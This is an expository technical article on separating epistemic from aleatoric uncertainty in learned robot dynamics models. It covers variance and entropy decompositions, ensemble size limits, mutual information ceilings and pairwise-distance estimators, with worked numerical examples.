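# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in neural dynamics models

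## Learned dynamics models and the two kinds of uncertainty

A dynamics model is a function, learned from data, that takes the current state of a system and an action and gives a probability distribution over the next state. For a wheeled robot, the state might be its position, heading and speed, and the action a steering angle and a motor torque. A neural dynamics model uses a neural network as this function. It is trained on transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Many researchers use the wider term "world model". *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the narrow sense of that term in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, as a learned transition function plus a predictor of reward.

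A learned dynamics model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the system, which makes the same action in the same state lead to different results. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data to determine how the system behaves. Either can produce a forecast with a wide spread, and the sensible response depends on the cause.

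### What the models are for

One use of a learned dynamics model is planning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that tries out many candidate action sequences on the model, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out only its first action and then plans again from the resulting state. This approach is attractive because it needs less real data. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the method needed 8 times fewer samples than one standard method that learns without a model, and 125 times fewer than another.

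Models can also generate data for training a control policy (the rule that picks actions). In one scheme, the program starts from states that the real system has visited, feeds the model its own outputs for several steps, and trains the policy on the resulting artificial transitions. Each multi-step prediction is called a rollout. The policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) builds on this scheme by cutting a rollout short where the model is too uncertain.

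Dynamics models are also used in safety checks. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use a latent dynamics model, which predicts in a learned compressed representation of camera images. Their filter runs a proposed action through the model and estimates how close the robot would then come to failure, even if it acted as safely as possible from there. If it would come too close, a fallback action replaces the proposed one. They also give a toy example in which such a filter fails. A simulated car must avoid two regions, and the training data contain no example of the car entering one of them. When they ran the model on actions leading into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe spot elsewhere, so a filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive into the hazard.

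### Noise and ignorance

For a given choice of state variables, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the next state that remains even if the true transition distribution is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which transition distribution is true. Total uncertainty is the spread of the prediction with both included.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but even the best possible model of the coin gives only probabilities.

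The terms *aleatoric* and *epistemic* are older than their use in machine learning. The first comes from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice, and the second from *episteme*, Greek for knowledge. Risk analysts had made the distinction by 1990, the date of the work cited for it in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Engineers who calculate the chance that a building or bridge will fail usually cite *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), which defines the terms from the modeller's point of view. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' spelling) if the modeller sees none. Engineers can use these labels to identify where further work could be useful.

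Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, draw the line a little differently. They treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the person analysing it. They add that although wind on a building is random, engineers estimate its statistics from a limited record of past winds, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain through lack of data. This complication matters for neural networks too. They say the theory is well understood, but many engineering calculations still mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

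Machine learning researchers adopted the distinction mainly as a claim about what data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, traces the most-cited wording to a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, who describe epistemic uncertainty as what one can explain away "given enough data". Young objects that the wrong sort of data may never remove it. One reason to prefer the definition in terms of the true transition distribution is that it leaves open whether data can remove epistemic uncertainty.

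Even so, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that the machine-learning literature uses each name for several distinct quantities. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, gives a case where two possible meanings of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose the evidence has ruled out all but two candidate models, and these two are certain of opposite outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as it can be if it means disagreement among the surviving candidates, but close to zero if it means how many survive. Work on dynamics models nearly always measures disagreement.

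### Why the line depends on the state variables

If a model of a small drone flying in gusty air includes only position and velocity in its state, gusts scatter the drone's next position around the predicted one. More flight data will not reduce this scatter, so the wind acts as noise, a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Adding a wind sensor's reading to the state makes much of the scatter predictable in principle, but only after the model has learned how wind of a given strength and direction affects the drone. Until then, the uncertainty about the wind's effect is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge.

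Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding a feature to the inputs tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data. They quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who say the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

In seismology, too, the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US panel reviewing a method for assessing earthquake hazard compared two models of a site in the eastern United States. In one, earthquakes strike at random across a region. In the other, they come from an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain location, orientation and state of stress. Because little is known about the faults, both models give about the same total uncertainty and average hazard, but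 a much larger share of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the fault model. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately ignorance.

That conclusion is less of a problem for a robot than for an earthquake survey, because the robot's sensors and designers fix the state variables, and this determines which part of the spread is noise. But the panel's example shows that the epistemic uncertainties of two models with different inputs cannot be compared as if they were the same quantity.

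### A vehicle with an unknown drift

A very small system is enough to show both kinds at work. A vehicle moves along a line according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + b + e(t)

where x(t) is its position at step t and u(t) the move that the controller commands. The term b is a constant drift, from a slight slope perhaps, or a steady headwind. Nobody knows its value beforehand; it comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and then stays the same for good. The term e(t) is noise, also normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, but fresh at every step. Uncertainty about b is epistemic and the spread of e(t) is aleatoric.

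Suppose the vehicle takes one step and lands 0.12 beyond the commanded position. That surplus equals b + e(t), and we can't tell from a single step how much of it is drift. Since the two terms had the same spread beforehand, the best estimate attributes 0.06 to the drift and 0.06 to the noise. The standard deviation of our uncertainty about b has fallen only from 0.1 to 0.071.

More steps separate the drift from the noise, because only the noise averages out. After n steps, the best estimate of b is the sum of the n surpluses divided by n + 1, and the remaining uncertainty in b has a standard deviation of 0.1/√(n + 1). This falls to 0.033 after 8 steps and 0.01 after 99, while the standard deviation of the noise in each step stays the same.

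Epistemic uncertainty also differs in that it can make random events depend on one another, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned engineers. An error in the estimate of b pushes every future step in the same direction, while the values of e(t) partly cancel out.

The calculation also assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A neural network has to estimate this figure from the scatter of the surpluses, as Li and colleagues' engineers do with their wind records. It can't do this from a single step, because one surplus has no scatter.

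### Posteriors, Bayesian networks and ensembles

The narrowing distribution over b is a posterior, the probability distribution over a model's parameters given the observed data. We compute it by multiplying the probability each parameter value had before the data by the probability of the data under that value, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The vehicle model has one parameter, and its posterior can be written in one line. The same rule applies to a neural network, which may have many thousands of parameters, its weights.

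A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. To make a prediction, one draws a set of weights, runs the network, and repeats with new draws. The spread of the resulting predictions reflects uncertainty that the data have not resolved. The difficulty is computing the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. Chua and colleagues note that accurate inference is possible with enough computing power, but that most people settle for approximations, and that constructing good Bayesian networks was still an open problem when they wrote.

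A posterior can also mislead if no model in the chosen family fits the system well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat doubt about the family as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty that is very hard to quantify and that practitioners mostly ignore. They think ignoring it is fairly safe for neural networks, which can represent almost any function. It would be unsafe for the one-parameter vehicle model, because if the slope varied along the track, more data would narrow the posterior over the single constant b around a value that is wrong nearly everywhere.

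The usual substitute for a Bayesian network is the probabilistic ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, called members, that each output a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance output, called the variance head, estimates the noise. A single network of this kind does not capture epistemic uncertainty, and Chua and colleagues point out that its variance can take arbitrary values far from the training data. They therefore trained five members, each on its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing N times with replacement from the N recorded transitions, so that some transitions appear more than once and others drop out. The spread of the members' predictions, called their disagreement, serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

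A handful of networks can stand in for a posterior because a posterior gives most of its weight to parameter settings that fit the data well, and each trained network is one such setting. The networks agree where transitions are plentiful, since all settings that fit the data must predict nearly the same thing there, but their predictions can differ in regions with no transitions to constrain them.

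An ensemble is a rough sample from a posterior, and the approximation can be worst when data are scarce. In the vehicle example, suppose each member estimates b by averaging the surpluses in its own resampled data. After 24 steps, the members' estimates will typically have a standard deviation of about 0.02, as does the exact posterior. After one step, every resampled dataset contains the same single transition, so all members produce the same estimate and disagreement is zero, although the true uncertainty about b is still 0.071. Real networks also start from different random weights, which adds some spread, but Young shows that disagreement can then depend more on the training settings than on how much is known.

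### Why one number is not enough

Averaging over a posterior gives a good forecast but loses the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is unknown, where every bias is equally likely. The predicted probability of heads is one half for both coins.

The same happens with two vehicles. One has the unknown drift and noise described above, and its first step has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The other has no drift and noise of 0.14, so their one-step forecasts are identical. After 99 observed steps, the standard deviation of the forecast for the first vehicle has fallen to almost exactly 0.10, while that for the second is still 0.14.

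For some decisions, the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is irrelevant. The National Academies panel observed that a rational person should bet on a coin the same way before the flip, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and after it, when the coin lies covered and the uncertainty is epistemic. Many Bayesians argue likewise that an agent forced to choose now needs only the total uncertainty. This holds only if nothing learned later can alter the choice. The panel gave the counterexample of a building that meets the safety limit today. If a later study raises the estimated hazard above the limit, the owner must pay to strengthen the building, and a sensible design allows for that possibility.

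A robot with a learned model can nearly always wait or collect more transitions before it tries anything risky. This is the right approach for the drifting vehicle, because a few dozen steps in open space remove most of the doubt about b. A controller that kept a wide distance from obstacles because of the drift would give up space unnecessarily. The same steps do not help the vehicle with large noise, which needs a permanent safety margin. Seo and colleagues expect a safety filter that runs on a mixture of the two kinds of uncertainty to err in both directions. It may allow dangerous actions in situations where the model has no data, or block harmless ones because the system is naturally noisy.

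## Splitting the variance of a prediction

The simplest way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to use variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of independent contributions add. On the drifting vehicle's first step, the drift and the noise each contribute 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.02. A neural network has no single parameter for the drift, and its noise may change from state to state, but the law of total variance lets us add the two contributions in the same way.

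### Deriving the law

Fix a state and an action, and let y be one number in the next state, such as the position. Let θ be a model drawn from the posterior. It predicts that y has mean μ(θ) and variance v(θ). Averaging μ(θ) over the posterior gives the overall mean, m. We can think of the forecast as a draw in two stages, in which we pick a model and then pick a next state from that model's distribution. The distance of y from m then has two parts:

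y − m = (y − μ(θ)) + (μ(θ) − m)

Squaring both sides gives

(y − m)² = (y − μ(θ))² + (μ(θ) − m)² + 2(y − μ(θ))(μ(θ) − m)

Now average over y while holding the model fixed. The first term on the right becomes v(θ), by the definition of variance. The second does not contain y, so it stays as it is. The last term vanishes, because y equals μ(θ) on average. Averaging what remains over the models gives the law:

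Var[y] = (variance over θ of μ(θ)) + (average over θ of v(θ))

The derivation needs finite variances but no normal distributions.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) calls the variance of the predicted means epistemic because it excludes the noise within each model and reflects only our doubt about which model is right. The paper calls the average predicted variance aleatoric because it excludes the differences between the models' means and is the spread that would remain, on average, if we knew the right model. If data narrow the posterior to a single model, the epistemic term falls to zero and the aleatoric term becomes that model's variance.

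The aleatoric term is an estimate of the noise, averaged over every model consistent with the data, so it can be far from the true noise when the posterior is wide.

### Five members at two states

An ensemble replaces the posterior with M members of equal weight. If member i predicts mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ, and m is the average of the M means, the estimates are

epistemic variance = (1/M) × the sum of (μᵢ − m)²

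aleatoric variance = (1/M) × the sum of vᵢ

For example, an ensemble of five models might make predictions in two states. The system often visits state A, where it is noisy, and rarely visits state B, where it is quiet.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 |
| Variance predicted by each member | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.001 / 5 = 0.0002 | 0.20 / 5 = 0.04 |
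| Aleatoric variance | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| Total variance | 0.0402 | 0.0402 |

The total variance is the same at both states, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. More data at A could remove only 0.0002 of the variance, too little to visibly change the forecast. More data at B could reduce the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.014.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) treats an ensemble as a mixture in which every member is equally likely to supply the outcome. The total in the table is the variance of that mixture. For convenience, the paper then replaces the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The mixture is already close to normal at state A, but at state B it consists of five narrow spikes, each with a standard deviation of 0.014 and at least 0.1 from its neighbours. Both states get the same normal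 distribution, so the replacement removes the difference between them.

The split also depends on the model having a variance head. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) derives the general formula but uses one constant noise variance in its experiments. A model like this cannot represent one input as noisier than another, so any difference in total variance between two inputs counts as epistemic.

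### How precise five members are

Chua and colleagues found five members sufficient in all their experiments, and *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) also trains five, following the advice of the deep ensembles paper. But Chua and colleagues were judging how well the controller performed, not how accurately a variance can be estimated from five predictions.

If the members' means are independent draws from a normal distribution, dividing by five gives, on average, only four fifths of the true variance, because each deviation is measured from the members' own average. Dividing by four corrects this. The epistemic variances become 0.00025 at A and 0.05 at B, which raises the totals to 0.04025 and 0.0502, so they no longer match.

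Random error is a bigger problem than this bias. The standard deviation of the corrected estimate, as a fraction of the true variance, is √(2/(M − 1)). That is 71% for five members and falls to 10% only at about 200. With five members, the estimate lies between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true value in 95% of ensembles. If two states have the same true epistemic variance and independent errors, one estimate will be more than twice the other half the time. A controller should therefore give little weight to a factor of two, although a factor of 200, as between A and B, is far too large to be due to chance.

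Errors at nearby states are correlated, because the same five networks make the predictions at all of them. This makes comparisons between neighbouring states somewhat safer, but averaging the disagreement over a neighbourhood does little to reduce the error.

Even two networks can give an estimate that is right on average. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) uses half the squared difference between two networks' outputs, which is the corrected formula with M = 2. The networks predict the distribution of total future reward by outputting many quantiles (levels that the reward stays below with given probabilities), and the paper averages the estimate over all of them. If the outputs are uncorrelated, the error shrinks as the number of quantiles grows, and one illustration uses 50. A dynamics model with six state variables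 has far fewer outputs to average over.

A small ensemble usually degrades the aleatoric estimate less, because that estimate is an average rather than a spread. If all five variance heads output nearly the same value, a sixth member would be unlikely to change the average much.

### Several state dimensions

For a state with several variables, a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance. Its diagonal holds the variance of each variable, and the other entries record how the variables vary together. If model θ predicts covariance matrix C(θ), the law becomes

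Cov[y] = (covariance over θ of μ(θ)) + (average over θ of C(θ))

The corresponding estimates for an ensemble are

epistemic covariance = (1/M) × the sum of (μᵢ − m)(μᵢ − m)ᵀ

aleatoric covariance = (1/M) × the sum of Cᵢ

where each μᵢ is now a column of numbers and ᵀ turns a column into a row.

Chua and colleagues' networks output only the diagonal of Cᵢ, so their aleatoric matrix cannot represent noise that moves two variables together, such as a gust that pushes a drone north and tilts it. Any correlation in the total covariance has to come from disagreement between ensemble members, even if wind is the real cause.

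A small ensemble also misses epistemic uncertainty in some directions of the state space. The five members' deviations from their average sum to zero, so they span at most four independent directions. With ten state variables, disagreement is exactly zero in at least six independent directions, even if epistemic uncertainty there is large.

Many uses need a single number, but adding the variances together makes the result depend on the units. Suppose the members' predictions for a wheeled robot have a standard deviation of 5 cm in position and 0.02 radians in heading. In metres and radians, the variances are 0.0025 and 0.0004, so position makes up 86% of the sum. If we measure heading in degrees, its variance becomes 1.3 and heading makes up more than 99% of the sum. A robot that explores by seeking the largest sum would behave differently just because we changed the units.

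A common remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in the training data. The sum no longer depends on units, but it now depends on what the robot has done so far. A variable that has hardly moved gets a tiny divisor, which makes slight disagreement look large. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) takes the logarithm of the matrix's determinant instead. Changing units adds the same constant to the logarithm at every state, so the ranking of states stays the same. But with five ensemble members and more than four state variables, the determinant of the epistemic matrix is zero, so its logarithm is undefined.

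When a task depends on one quantity, it is better to split the variance of that quantity. For a robot near a flat wall, that quantity is its distance to the wall. If w is a unit vector pointing straight away from the wall and C is the covariance of the robot's position, the variance of the distance is wᵀCw. The law splits this variance into two parts, both in square metres.

Depeweg and colleagues take square roots of the variances to get back to the prediction's units. This is best done last, because standard deviations do not add. At state B, the two parts have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.014, which sum to 0.214, but the total standard deviation is 0.2005.

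### When the labels are right

The two estimates add up to the variance of the mixture for any set of means and variances, even if the members were trained badly. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the estimates are correctly labeled as epistemic and aleatoric. The labels are correct only if the members represent the posterior and each variance head outputs only the noise variance.

If the members are too alike, the epistemic part comes out too small. Suppose training had pulled the five predictions at B ten times closer together, to 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03. The epistemic variance would fall from 0.04 to 0.0004 even with no new data. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) raises this concern about its own ensemble, noting that an earlier method for splitting ensemble variance assumes great diversity among the models, which the benchmark's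 five identical models lacked.

Bayesian neural networks have the same difficulty, since their posteriors are approximate too. Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method they treat as the gold standard. One setting of their method split the uncertainty much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, but two others, including the widely used variational Bayes, did not. They split entropy, which the next section covers, rather than variance, but the variance formula relies on the same posterior.

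The condition on the variance heads fails most plainly when the system has no noise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies learned substitutes for engineering simulations that always give the same output for the same input. The fitted variance is still above zero because the substitutes do not reproduce every feature of the simulation. The paper calls this part "learned model-discrepancy variance" and does not interpret it as physical randomness. It would likewise be wrong to label this variance aleatoric in a dynamics model trained on a noiseless simulator. Even when the system is noisy, training can push epistemic uncertainty into the variance heads, for reasons covered in a later section.

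### Disagreement about the noise

Even with an exact posterior and perfect variance heads, the epistemic term does not capture uncertainty about the noise variance itself. Suppose an ensemble has two members that predict the same mean, but one predicts a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 9. The epistemic variance is zero because the means are equal, and the aleatoric and total variances are both 5.

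The members still disagree about how likely extreme outcomes are. If the noise is normal and a safety limit lies 4 units above the predicted mean, the chance of crossing it is about 3 in 100,000 under one member and 9 in 100 under the other. This disagreement is epistemic uncertainty because it concerns which transition distribution is true, and more data would show which member is closer. The formula counts only epistemic uncertainty about the mean.

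*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be zero only if a single model remains, and proves that the variance-based measure can be zero when more than one does. The paper still finds that this measure meets more of its requirements than the entropy-based one, partly because none of the variance terms can be negative.

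The gap arises because the variance split scores only the mean of a forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the extra penalty for forecasting with a model instead of the true distribution. If the penalty is the squared error of the predicted mean, this framework gives the variance split. A forecast with the right mean and the wrong variance then incurs no extra penalty, so it adds nothing to the epistemic term.

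Ignoring disagreement about variances did little harm in the tests that Fishkov and colleagues ran. The squared-error measure ranked an unfamiliar input above a familiar one 82.0% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a measure that also responds to disagreement about variances. The squared-error measure was clearly better at identifying inaccurate predictions to reject. But neither test depends on getting the noise level right, which a robot must do near a safety limit.

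In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) plan with an ensemble of dynamics models and try to close the gap by adding the variance of the members' predicted variances to the variance of their means. For the pair above, the added term is 16, more than three times the total variance of 5, so the result can no longer be a share of the total. The two terms also have different units. With positions in metres, the variance of the means is in square metres and the added term is in metres to the fourth power, so switching to centimetres multiplies the first by ten thousand and the second by a hundred million. Vlastelica and colleagues use the sum as an exploration bonus, with a weight the designer chooses, and for that purpose it only has to be larger where the members disagree more. Adding the variance of the predicted standard deviations instead would at least keep the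 units consistent, and would add 1 for members with standard deviations of 1 and 3.

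## Splitting the entropy of a prediction

The epistemic term in the variance split depends only on the members' means, so it is zero when two members predict the same mean but different noise. Entropy depends on the whole shape of a distribution, so the epistemic term in the entropy split responds to any difference between the members' predictions, including a difference in variance.

### Entropy and mutual information

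If a forecast gives an outcome the probability p, the surprise at seeing that outcome is −ln p. This is zero for an outcome that was certain and grows as p gets smaller. Entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, or ln 2 = 0.69 nats, where the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a continuous quantity such as position, a density takes the place of the probability:

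H(y) = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy

For a normal distribution with variance v, the integral is ½ ln(2πev), so doubling the standard deviation adds 0.69 nats. Entropy can be negative because a density can be greater than 1. Each member's forecast, for example, has an entropy of −0.19 nats at state A and −2.84 nats at state B. Changing the units of y also shifts every entropy by the same amount. The epistemic term avoids both problems. It is a difference between two entropies, so the shift cancels, and it is never negative.

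To derive it, draw a model θ from the posterior and then a next state y from that model's distribution, as in the variance split. Let p(y|θ) be the density that model θ gives to y, and p(y) the density in the forecast averaged over all the models. The mutual information between y and θ, written I(y; θ), is the average over both draws of

ln [p(y|θ) / p(y)]

It measures how much better the model that produced the outcome predicted it than the averaged forecast did. The logarithm of the ratio is ln p(y|θ) − ln p(y). The first part averages to minus the mean entropy of the single models, and the second part, with its minus sign, averages to the entropy of the averaged forecast. Rearranging gives

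H(y) = (average over θ of H(y|θ)) + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, called the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the right model, so it serves as the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and it is zero only if all the models the posterior allows make the same forecast.

### The information in the next state

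By Bayes' rule, p(y|θ)/p(y) equals p(θ|y)/p(θ), the factor by which seeing the next state y changes the probability of model θ. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives the average drop in the posterior's entropy when we see y. The epistemic part of the forecast is therefore also the expected information gain, which is how much we expect to learn about the model from the next state.

Statisticians used this quantity to plan experiments long before anyone used it to split a neural network's forecast. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, traces the approach to work by Lindley in 1956. He notes that an experimenter can use it to choose measurements without knowing what decisions the data will later serve. He adds that a likely weakness is the assumption that the true system is among the models considered. For example, if the slope of the drifting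 vehicle's track varies, then after 99 steps on one stretch the constant-drift model gives an expected gain close to zero everywhere, even where the slope is quite different.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed why the information gain is easier to calculate from forecasts than from parameters. Calculating it from parameters requires updating the posterior for every possible result of every candidate measurement. With 1,000 candidate actions and 100 imagined next states for each, a robot would have to retrain its model 100,000 times to choose one action. Calculating it from the entropy of the forecasts requires only the current posterior, and a next state has far fewer dimensions than a network has weights. They called their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks the input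 where individual models give confident predictions but the average of those predictions is uncertain.

BALD differs from an older method that picks the input with the highest total entropy. The two methods pick the same input if the noise is equal everywhere, because the aleatoric term is then constant. If the noise varies, the older method keeps picking the noisiest inputs even after the model has learned all it can about them.

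### Normal distributions

Suppose the models' means have a normal distribution with variance s², and every model predicts normal noise with variance v. The averaged forecast is then normal with variance s² + v, and subtracting the two entropies gives

I(y; θ) = ½ ln(1 + s²/v)

On the vehicle's first step, s² and v are both 0.01, so the mutual information is ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. Calculating from the parameter gives the same answer. Observing the step halves the variance of our normal distribution over the drift, from 0.01 to 0.005, which lowers its entropy by ½ ln 2. The first 99 steps together provide 2.3 nats, and the hundredth adds only 0.005.

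The formula depends only on the ratio of the two variances. An epistemic variance of 1 gives 0.35 nats if the noise variance is 1, but 0.05 nats if the noise variance is 9. We are equally uncertain about the mean in both cases, but we learn less from a single observation when the noise is larger. It would take nine observations at the noisier state to learn as much about the mean as we learn from one at the quieter state.

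Mutual information is useful for a robot deciding what to try next, but dangerous for one deciding how far to stay from a wall, because a low score may mean only that the place is noisy. The predicted mean could still be wrong by a metre, and the robot needs the epistemic variance in square metres to know that. As the noise goes to zero, the mutual information goes to infinity for any uncertainty about the mean, however small.

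The ratio does solve the problem of units, because measuring heading in degrees instead of radians multiplies both variances by the same factor. For several state variables, the formula becomes half the log of the ratio of the determinants of the total and aleatoric covariances. Both determinants are positive as long as every variable has some noise, so the result is defined even with five ensemble members and ten state variables, where the determinant of the epistemic covariance is zero.

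### The ceiling on an ensemble

Putting the variances from states A and B into the formula gives 0.0025 nats at A and 2.65 nats at B. The first figure is right for the five-member ensemble, but the second is impossible. In an ensemble, θ is the index of a member, so observing the next state can at most reveal which of the five members it came from. That is ln 5 = 1.61 nats of information. For M equally weighted members, the maximum is ln M.

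In state B, the mutual information is already at its ceiling, 1.61 nats to two decimal places. The five predictions are at least seven standard deviations apart, so a single observation would almost always identify the member it came from. If the predictions were ten times farther apart, the epistemic variance would rise a hundredfold, but the mutual information would hardly change. A robot that explores by mutual information would therefore give nearly the same score to a state where its members differ clearly and one where they differ much more.

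The formula gives a higher figure because it replaces the five spikes with one normal distribution, which has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. Which figure is better depends on what the ensemble members represent. If they are a sample from a normal posterior over the mean, 2.65 nats is closer to the truth, and the ensemble would need at least 15 members to reach it.

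The same property of the normal distribution limits the entropy difference for the two members with equal means and variances of 1 and 9. Their mixture has variance 5, so its entropy is at most ½ ln(2πe × 5). Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves at most 0.26 nats. Numerical integration gives 0.19 nats, and the maximum for any two members is ln 2 = 0.69. The disagreement that was missing from the variance split therefore appears in the entropy split, but a reader could not tell from 0.19 nats that the two members' estimates of the chance of crossing the safety limit differ by a factor of thousands.

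Sometimes we don't want to learn about the noise level. Houlsby and colleagues handle this by dividing the parameters into those of interest and the rest, and averaging over the rest before calculating any entropies. If the noise variance is among the rest, the two members count as a single model and the epistemic term goes back to zero.

### Estimating the entropy of a mixture

The aleatoric term is easy to calculate for an ensemble with normal outputs because each member's entropy has a formula. The total is harder because the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no closed form. One solution is to draw many next states from the mixture and average −ln p(y) over them. This average converges to the true entropy, but an accurate estimate takes more samples as the number of state variables grows.

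If a model generates samples but has no formula for its density, we can estimate its entropy from the distances between samples. Samples from a concentrated distribution lie close together, so entropy is low when each sample is typically close to its nearest neighbours. The estimate is good only when the prediction has few dimensions.

A third approach needs no samples. Kolchinsky and Tracey's *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (2017) estimates a mixture's entropy from how far apart its components are. Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, apply the idea to ensembles. If D(i, j) measures how far member j's forecast is from member i's, the estimate is

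I ≈ −(1/M) × the sum over i of ln[(1/M) × the sum over j of exp(−D(i, j))]

If all the forecasts are identical, every D is zero and so is the estimate. If no two forecasts overlap, D is infinite for every pair of different members and the estimate is ln M.

Setting D to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) over outcomes drawn from member i, gives an upper bound on the true value. Setting it to the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫√(pᵢpⱼ) dy, gives a lower bound. For the members with variances 1 and 9, the lower and upper bounds are 0.12 and 0.46 nats. At B, where the forecasts barely overlap, both are 1.61. At A they are 0.00125 and 0.005, half and twice the true value. The bias matters little for ranking states, and it left the ranking intact in Berry and Meger's tests.

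Berry and Meger trained five-member dynamics models of simulated robots, adding ten new transitions at a time and using each method to choose where to collect them. The pairwise estimates were 10 to 100 times faster than sampling. After 100 rounds on Humanoid, whose predicted state has 257 numbers, the typical prediction error was 3.4 with either pairwise estimate, 6.6 with random choice and 10.7 with sampling. These results overstate the difference between the estimators, because sampling was so slow that it was limited to 100 candidates per round, compared with 10,000 for the pairwise estimates. On Hopper, whose predicted state has 11 numbers, sampling did as well as the pairwise estimates once it had enough samples. On Ant, a four-legged robot, neither pairwise estimate beat random choice.

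### Networks with a random input

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) credits Depeweg and colleagues with using entropy to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in neural networks. Depeweg and colleagues wanted to model systems whose noise is not normally distributed. In one of their tests, called wet-chicken, a canoeist paddles on a river five units wide and five long that ends in a waterfall. The current carries the canoe toward the waterfall, turbulence moves it randomly, and going over the edge sends it back to the start. Near the waterfall, the canoe's next position is either close to the edge or at the other end of the river. A network that outputs one mean and one variance would predict that the canoe will probably be somewhere in between.

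Their Bayesian neural network receives an extra input, z, drawn at random for each transition. The weights determine how z affects the outcome, so the canoe can go over the edge for some values of z and stay on the river for others. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, they hold one set of weights fixed, draw z many times, estimate the entropy of the next states, and then average that entropy over sets of weights. To measure total uncertainty, they draw new weights along with each z. They estimate both entropies from nearest neighbours, using 500 sets of weights and 500 values of z.

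In the first of two simpler tests, the size of the noise varied with the input, and the 750 data points formed three clusters with gaps between them. The epistemic estimate was high in the gaps and low in the clusters, but the total did not show where the gaps were. In the second test, each outcome came from one of two curves at random, and the data thinned out to the right. The aleatoric estimate was lowest near the point where the curves cross, as it should be, and the epistemic estimate rose to the right. An earlier version of this work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), also reports that the epistemic estimate dipped slightly around the crossing. It suggests that a two-curve pattern takes more data to learn than a single curve.

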